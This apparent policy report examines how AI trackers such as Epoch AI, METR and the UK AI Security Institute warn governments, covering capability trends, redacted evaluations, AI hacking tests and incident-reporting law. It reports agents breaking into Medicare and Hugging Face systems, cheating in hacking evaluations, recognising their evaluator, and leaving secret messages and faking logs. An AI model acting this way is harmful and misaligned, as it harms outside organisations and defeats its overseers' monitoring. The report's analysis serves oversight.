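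*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this kind of conversion. It argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't establish how much better one is than another, since a small rise in score might bring a huge practical gain or none at all. The objection is sound for usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index. But "two months early" is a claim about test scores, which is enough for a signal that something may have changed.

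A break in the trend would require several models, preferably from different companies, to stay above the old line for months; one high score isn't enough. Epoch AI gives each model a 90 per cent credible interval, a range that probably contains its true score. If that range were three points either way, chance alone could explain Fable 5.2's early arrival. There was a little evidence of a break by mid-November, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had joined Fable 5.2 at the top.

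Even then, an analyst has to tell a one-off jump from a faster pace. Suppose the frontier normally rises 14 points a year. After six months, it will be 14 points higher whether it jumps seven points overnight and then returns to its usual pace, or doubles its pace without a jump. After two years, though, it will be 35 points higher with the jump and 56 with the doubled pace, a difference of 18 months' progress at the old pace. A minister would want to know well before then which of the two is happening.

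*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes a way to detect accelerations. Epoch AI concedes that the paper tests a simple case in which the pace changes at a single moment, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual.

METR faced the same problem when it used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the company's pace of improvement had roughly doubled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted quite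 well. All these figures are above 1, so there probably was some acceleration, but its size is much less clear.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit based in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring the time horizons of AI models. Its staff record how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, then have AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they plot success against the logarithm of the human time, so that each doubling of that time counts as an equal step. They then fit a curve, and the model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve drops to a 50 per cent success rate.

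METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, taken from the same curve, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes as more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without checking it. If each doubling of a task's length halved the odds of success, a model that completed half of 12-hour tasks would complete two-thirds of six-hour tasks and 80 per cent of three-hour tasks. Its 50 per cent horizon would be 12 hours, but its 80 per cent horizon would be only three.

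METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026 it removed flawed tasks from its task set and increased the number of long tasks, those that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates that horizons were by then growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate. The British institute's separate figures for hacking also show the doubling time getting shorter.

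Forecasters struggled to keep up with AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within the first few months of that year.

### When models outgrow the tasks

METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the time horizon of Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three doublings above the bottom, which is over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. The uncertainty grew because the model could already do most of the tasks. METR estimates the horizon from the task length at which a model starts to fail, and few of its tasks were long enough for Opus 4.6 to fail them. METR also had to estimate how long many of the longest tasks take humans, because nobody had been timed doing them.

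*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that METR's graph cut off the top of this range, so readers couldn't see that Opus 4.6 might be a year ahead of the trend. This is a serious fault in a graph that people use for early warning, because the missing part was the alarming one. The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but a task that takes a person a month takes at least a month to time, and a reply to the post says that researchers had already spent several years' worth of work on a set that was still incomplete.

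METR published a new task set on 20 November 2026, with more open-ended and much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse where success depended on judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Progress on tasks that software can mark may therefore be a poor guide to how soon AI could run a research project by itself.

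Outsiders have also checked METR's statistics. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. A horizon of 12 hours might really be five hours or 28.

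Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth may have been easy to achieve, which makes the later growth more impressive.

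The harshest criticism is that the horizons don't match real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent success, the horizons that Naam derives from METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from the method, because Naam converts ECI scores into time horizons and the companies judge success differently. But even if the true ratio were ten, a 12-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can take over a 12-hour job. METR's measurements are better for tracking how fast AI is changing than for deciding what a model can safely do today.

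### What METR could see at Anthropic

Epoch AI works mostly from public information, so it can publish almost everything it knows. METR increasingly works inside companies, which gives it access to more information but limits how much it can publish.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a trial assessment of the danger that AI agents might act against the companies using them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR tested internal models and wrote a private report for each company. The terms, quoted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, let the companies decide what non-public evidence METR disclosed but gave them no editorial control.

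Anthropic went further in the autumn, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. It also said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. By then METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic. They spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

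In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had passed that mark. METR used its access to the private figures to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

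Nobody outside could have discovered that from public data. But METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. If the models did cross the threshold in July, the public learned of it almost one time-horizon doubling later.

### The dispute over the redactions

METR's main study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared the same day and opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and its agreement with Anthropic let it disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

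Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business, innovation, science and trade committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. Byrne gave the company a week to supply the full text of the METR safety report or justify each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, called them serious, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

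Byrne (2026) answered the same day in a letter with the same title. He argued that if the objection was to publication, the company could still show the report to the committee in confidence. He also thought White's reasoning suggested that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for the report by 11 December.

Byrne has the stronger argument, because White's letter gives no separate reason for refusing a confidential copy. There may be one, since a select committee has several members and staff, and a leak could not be undone. Anthropic could address that risk by showing the evidence to the British institute, which already handles companies' secrets, and letting it tell the committee whether METR's conclusions are sound.

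METR can cite its candour about what was missing and its willingness to correct the company's public account as evidence of its independence. But it needs Anthropic's permission for its next visit, even if no money changes hands. The terms of an earlier review were stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication entirely, though it removed nothing.

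### FrontierMath and who pays

Epoch AI has also had trouble over funding from a developer. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but Epoch AI disclosed this only in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was funding the project, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

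Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that the group should have been more open. He said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. This doesn't prove cheating, because the public version was a different model and OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test. But readers in December had no independent figure to compare with OpenAI's, and before then they couldn't have known that they needed one.

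The research behind the ECI also received money from a developer, Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* nevertheless describes the index itself as an independent product. Epoch AI publishes the formula, so sceptics can at least test whether Google's models score suspiciously high.

### How quickly the news travels, and to whom

The trackers publish quickly compared with official reports. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch AI published the model's ECI score in its newsletter two days later. The Associated Press covered METR's study on the day it came out, in a story that Scripps News carried as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

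Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, comes out once a year, usually in the spring. It collects figures on research, investment, education, laws and public opinion, and takes some of its data on models from Epoch AI. It is a good source for a minister planning a university budget, but if time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between editions.

Governments use the trackers' work mainly as material for their own analysis. The OECD based its scenarios for 2030 on METR's original doubling time, although METR had found a faster pace by the time the OECD published them. The European Commission has hired METR as a contractor. Byrne's committee used METR's study to demand answers from a company.

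It is harder to find a government that changed course because of one of these measurements. The British institute's directors wrote to Burnham 24 days after METR's study appeared, but the passages he read aloud don't mention METR, and the institute had its own evidence.

METR's study also did not include a forecast that a government could plan around. Mowshowitz (2026) supplied one in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a "naive extrapolation" put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Nobody was responsible for advising officials on how seriously to take that forecast.

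METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that its work should feed into "government risk tracking", but names no official to receive it. A government could fix this easily by appointing someone to receive warnings and agreeing on what should trigger one. Epoch AI, for instance, might contact that person whenever the frontier on the ECI moved seven points above its trend. That is six months of progress at the old pace, and Fable 5.2 would not have reached this threshold.

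## How much notice was given of AI's hacking abilities

Advance notice is easier to measure for hacking than for any other dangerous AI ability. Testers have published results on AI hacking since 2024, governments have responded, and by late 2026 it was causing real damage. In the timeline, AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute and NCSC is the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

| Date | Kind of event | What happened |
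|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Measurement | AISI publishes its first technical results, including hacking tests |
| December 2024 | Measurement | The British and American institutes report on a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model |
| December 2025 | Measurement | AISI reports that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every eight months |
| April 2026 | New model | Anthropic reports on Mythos Preview, and AISI publishes its own tests within six days |
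| May 2026 | Measurement | AISI publishes a faster doubling time of 4.7 months |
| June 2026 | Warning | The cyber agencies of five countries say that major change is months away |
| 12 June 2026 | Government action | The United States forces Anthropic to withdraw two models |
| 19 June 2026 | Near-harm | An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian government portal |
| July 2026 | Measurement | AISI finds that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months |
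| July 2026 | Near-harm | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, and models in an AISI test target real people |
| 12 October 2026 | Government action | Britain announces new defences |
| October 2026 | Harm | Attackers compromise the European Commission, reportedly with an AI tool |
| 3 November 2026 | Warning | The NCSC warns of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents |
| 26 November 2026 | Harm | An attack leads Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline |
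| 1 December 2026 | Measurement | AISI reports that two models have solved its hardest hacking test |

Most of the early notice came from the AI Security Institute, as its list of posts shows. The OECD's monitor relied on the press, the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report came too early to cover Mythos Preview, and the EU's panel didn't exist until June. The American centre's best-known hacking results were for Chinese models.

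### A doubling time that kept shrinking

In February, AISI estimated a doubling time of under five months, but it did not make the estimate public at first. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* published the exact figure, 4.7 months, in May. By then, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already exceeded that rate, and AISI staff could not tell whether this was a one-off or a new, faster trend.

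Three months is a long time to delay publishing such a figure, because at the February pace the length of task AI can complete grows by more than half in that time. Still, ministers could have read it in May, six months before the institute's directors wrote to Burnham.

The February estimate was fairly robust. Leaving out any one model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data gave 4.2 months for software tasks. Lyptus Research, a private group, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. All three estimates were based on similar methods, so they could share a flaw, but they used different tasks.

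The bigger problem was that the test became too easy for the models. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. When the staff removed their limit on computing power, success rates were too high for them to calculate a time horizon.

A rough calculation suggests that AI's hacking abilities grew much faster than the trend predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, could complete 16-minute hacking tasks 80 per cent of the time. Reaching eight-hour tasks would take almost five doublings, which would have happened by the end of 2028 if each took eight months, or by August 2027 if each took 4.7 months. Mythos Preview was completing eight-hour tasks by May 2026. Some of the gap is because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best hacking model of its day.

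AISI responded by building harder tests. Its latest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company with valuable research to protect. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security than earlier ones and that AISI's staff didn't deliberately leave a way in. The staff spent five months building the test, and models solved it the first time it was used.

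*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

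Nobody was defending the test network, which was smaller than most companies' networks, and a setup mistake gave the models more internal access than the staff intended. The staff had also switched off the models' safeguards. The NCSC cautioned that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Even so, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra about three months before the public learned that it could do what it did in the test.

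The institute therefore foresaw that AI's hacking abilities would improve but underestimated how quickly, first with its eight-month figure, then with its 4.7-month figure and again with Zero Energy. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, denies that the impressive results of Mythos and GPT-5.5 reflect a sudden jump in ability. If that is right, someone with better measurements might have predicted those results. But anyone planning from the government's published numbers would have expected several more years, or at least many more months, to prepare.

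### How long before open models catch up

The time defenders have to prepare depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In June, AISI warned that open models could soon match the hacking ability of Mythos, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, as it had in the American centre's tests. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has few simulations of this kind.

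Open models were also cheaper. A long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

The lag may change after a big advance in the best models. In late July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model about to become open, was still well behind the best closed models. But the July range gives a rough estimate of the time left after Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra came out around the start of September, so a comparable open model might arrive between January and April 2027. A company that first heard of the danger on 1 December would have one to four months to prepare.

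### Models that attacked real systems during tests

Between July and October 2026, several developers and the British institute disclosed that models had acted against real outsiders during tests or internal use.

| Who was running the model | Whom it affected | When it happened | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | April to July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 19 June | By 24 September |
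| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July | By 21 July |
| AISI | An open-source software project and its users | 25 to 28 July | 4 August |
| Anthropic | Philadelphia police | July | October |

By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth break-in. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September.

The people running the models were often not the first to notice the hacking. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the Hugging Face investigation who said OpenAI missed the attack for a week. By the time OpenAI noticed, others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

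AISI was much quicker. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security staff spotted unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. They then found unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. They told GitHub, the site that hosts the software project, and contacted others affected. Cyber Daily dates the public report to 4 August, a week after the discovery.

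But the activity had gone on for three days before anyone at the institute noticed. The alert came from general network monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring for the test. Someone outside the institute who maintained the software had already rejected the model's malicious code.

In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site treated it as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

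The Australian case is the best documented, because the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and texts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved some data that wasn't public.
2. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had found the incident in a review of past runs.
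3. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Nobody read the message until the next afternoon.
4. On 15 September the agency confirmed the weakness.
5. It took nine days from the email for the news to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The news reached his office roughly 92 days after the break-in, and 83 of those days had passed before OpenAI sent the email. The remaining nine days also reflect poorly on the government, because Australia had an AI safety institute, but OpenAI's message went to a general inbox at another agency and nobody passed it on for more than a week.

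AISI had several clues that these incidents might happen. In March it published a test of whether agents could break out of the sealed environments they run in. In April it reported that an agent inside such an environment had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. On 21 July, a week before its staff discovered their own incident, it reported cheating in all its hacking evaluations.

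The staff had given models open internet access because they considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and they admit they didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Warning specialists call this "creep of normalcy", and here it happened to people whose job was to measure the change. Better scores alone might not have helped. An expert quoted by Scimex after the OpenAI incident argued that a benchmark score cannot capture a danger that develops through a long sequence of actions.

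### What Britain did with the notice

Britain announced its main response on 12 October. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that two pilots used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, and that the government would extend both pilots. The NCSC and AISI were also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Such incidents could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

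The legal measures were vaguer than the press had predicted. Ministers would explore changes to the cyber security bill and look at how organisations could report near misses. Such reports would be especially useful for warning because they could reveal a weakness before it caused harm, but the announcement didn't make them mandatory.

More money followed in November. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The government also set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents.

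The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions came on 26 November. How much notice the government had depends on which message counts as the warning:

- AISI had published its eight-month doubling time about 11 months earlier.
- The five cyber agencies had said "The timeline is not years, it is months" about five months earlier.
- The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had called a major attack like Australia's "likely, if not inevitable" 45 days earlier, according to Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.
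- The NCSC had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents 23 days earlier.
- It had reported that a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks was already under way two days earlier.

More urgent messages gave less notice. None of the public messages named the department, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to. A general warning was enough to justify checking every department's defences, but Burnham ordered that review only after the attack.

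The government also knew that its defences were weak. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reports that the government admitted in a plan published in January that years of work on its own cyber security had failed. It also said that protecting every government organisation from known weaknesses by 2030 would be impossible. A similar plan for the wider economy had been delayed repeatedly.

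The warnings therefore led to some useful preparation, but not enough in time. Unlike the official in the invented hospital case, British ministers heard about the danger repeatedly. Their problem was how long it takes to repair thousands of old systems. The government hasn't explained how the attackers got in, so it is still unclear whether faster repairs would have stopped this attack. The NCSC does say good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

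### The November count

On 30 November Burnham told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined (The Straits Times). *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also reports that the NCSC had seen such attacks increase since September. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that some of these attacks had knocked services offline or gained a foothold in other systems.

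On 3 November, the agency warned of a rise in the coming months, and officials said experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses. Three weeks later, the agency said AI-assisted attacks had begun to rise in September. The two statements measure slightly different things, but the increase had probably begun before the November warning.

Burnham's comparison, in which one month's attacks exceeded the previous six months' combined, implies that attacks roughly doubled every month if they grew at a steady rate. For example, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 add up to 63, just below the next number, 64. AISI's measure of hacking ability was doubling far more slowly. Attacks don't have to grow at the same rate as ability, since a small improvement can suddenly make a tool worth using, but the difference suggests that something else was also driving the count.

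The most likely explanation is the spread of cheap tools. According to Martin, the NCSC found attackers combining ready-made hacking software with open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster and more persistently. The count is therefore better evidence of criminals adopting AI than of the newest models giving them new abilities.

Some of the increase may also come from better detection. The current tools are noisy, so they are easy to spot. After months of warnings, more victims may also have been looking for signs of AI. A stealthier tool could cause more harm but lower the count because fewer victims would detect it.

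Burnham gave no number, so November's total could be as low as seven attacks, if each of the previous six months had one, or it could be in the thousands. It is also unclear what counts as "AI-assisted", which could cover anything from a criminal asking a chatbot to write an email to an agent carrying out a whole attack. Even about the attack on the work and pensions department, Burnham said the evidence indicated that AI tools had enabled it, then said in the same answer that the government was confirming this. The government hasn't said which agency made that judgement.

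## Whether any of these bodies has a duty to warn

None of the bodies that track AI for governments has a legal duty to warn anyone. The EU's scientific panel comes closest, but its members can choose whether to send an alert. Lawmakers in Europe and some American states have instead required AI companies to report certain incidents to a public office, which usually decides whether to tell anyone else.

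### Duty, power, permission and silence

A body with a duty to warn breaks a rule if its staff see a danger and keep quiet. A body with a power to warn can keep quiet, but if it warns, the recipient has to respond. If a body only has permission to warn, the recipient may ignore the warning. Some founding texts contain nothing about warnings.

| Body | Task or rule that bears on warning | Status |
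|---|---|---|
| European Systemic Risk Board (for comparison) | Must warn when it identifies a significant risk to financial stability | Duty |
| EU scientific panel | May send a qualified alert, which the AI Office must evaluate | Power |
| UK AI Security Institute | Gives governments a scientific understanding of AI risks and shares findings "appropriately" | Permission |
| US centre for AI testing | Evaluates models, and agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers | Permission |
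| UN scientific panel | May issue briefs between its annual reports | Permission |
| International AI Safety Report | Reviews the evidence without recommending policies | Silence |
| OECD AI Policy Observatory | Helps countries monitor AI | Silence |
| Epoch AI and METR | Choose their own work and publish what their agreements with companies allow | No public mandate |

These categories don't reliably predict who warns. The British institute's directors had only permission to warn, yet they wrote to the prime minister, while the EU panel has a formal power that it hasn't visibly used. But permission leaves the decision to whoever holds the job. If the directors' successors saw the same danger and decided not to write, they would break no rule.

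Even a duty leaves room for judgement, because the European board's own members decide which risks are significant.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up organisations like the British institute. In December 2025 the network that links such institutes took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. That name describes scientific work and doesn't mention warning, though a name is weak evidence of a mandate.

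An institute may also need someone to warn it. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the Medicare break-in nine days after OpenAI emailed a different agency.

### What AI companies have to report

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, "without undue delay". They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or serious damage to property.

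In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. Filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal cautions in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that this may not hold in practice. Companies that make high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, report under a different article, as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance.

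California's lawmakers had something close to warning in mind. According to the findings at the start of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, the state needed a law to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks" from the most advanced AI. The law requires companies to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
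- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law sets the bar at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A company loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

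The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions but gives companies less time. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

| | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
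| Normal time limit | "Without undue delay" | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from when the company has good reason to believe an incident has happened |
| If lives are in imminent danger | No separate limit in the article | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| Must the recipient pass it on? | The article doesn't require it | No, but it may | No, but it may |

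The last row matters most for warning. Suppose a company discovers a critical safety incident on 2 January 2027. It has until 17 January to tell California's emergency office, whose staff must review the report. They may send it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, security and public safety. They do not have to send out anything about the incident until an annual summary is due on 1 January 2028, almost a year after the discovery, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary would leave out the company's name.

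Both states also require something closer to advance notice. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must submit summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, normally every three months, even if nothing has gone wrong. New York's office may pass these summaries on to other government bodies. California's list of reports that officials may pass on includes incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but not the summaries. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security.

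It is also unclear which companies the California law covers, because it applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and companies don't always publish that figure. In late January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed that threshold, and only OpenAI was also known to meet the revenue test, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). A company whose model reached a dangerous ability with less computing power would have no duty to report. The state's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions.

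The penalties are small. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million in either state, rising to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

### An attack that nobody had to report

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The lawyers Arnold and Llerena reviewed the law's four definitions of a reportable incident and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack. Three of the definitions require actual harm on a scale that the attack didn't reach. The fourth requires that the model deceived its developer, that it did so outside a test designed to provoke deception, and that the risk of catastrophe was materially higher. Arnold and Llerena thought the first two requirements were arguable and the higher risk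 was the hardest to meet.

State officials agreed that the law didn't apply. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation they had done with OpenAI's permission. They found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

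Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring, so Snow had given the state's answer before the public knew one of the most relevant facts. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely. Investigators should decide that, but the law requires an answer before an investigation can begin.

The emergency office says in its defence that the law was never meant to make every hacking incident at an AI company reportable. This is reasonable for routine break-ins, but hard to accept for an attack in which about 700 AI agents took part. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

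OpenAI's security team had found the Medicare break-in by 12 August, 29 days before the company told Services Australia. California's and New York's reporting deadlines would not have applied, because nobody was hurt. If they had, California would have required a report by 27 August and New York by 15 August. The report would have gone to an office in Sacramento or New York, and nobody would have had a duty to tell the Australian government.

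Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on what the government could learn from a report. Companies would have to report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or that exposed a failure of safety measures. A company could send a brief notice first and add details once it had dealt with the emergency. They also want officials to have the power to investigate, since SB 53's reporting form collects little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

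Some now support a tougher law in California, including OpenAI, which asked for one in August (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that the state needs fuller information on serious incidents. Eight days later the governor's office released recommendations to widen incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and the shutdown power would go well beyond warning.

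### The case for giving an institute a duty

A duty to warn would make it a breach for an institute's staff to see a danger and tell nobody. Today, a public inquiry could criticise their judgement but could not say they had broken a rule. A duty would also counter the bystander effect, because one person would be accountable for deciding whether to warn.

Staff would also gain some protection. SB 53 offers a model, although it covers companies' employees and not government testers. Under it, a company may not punish an employee who assesses critical risks if that employee tells the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. In court, the employee need only show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A similar rule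 could protect an American government tester whose superiors said to drop an unwelcome finding.

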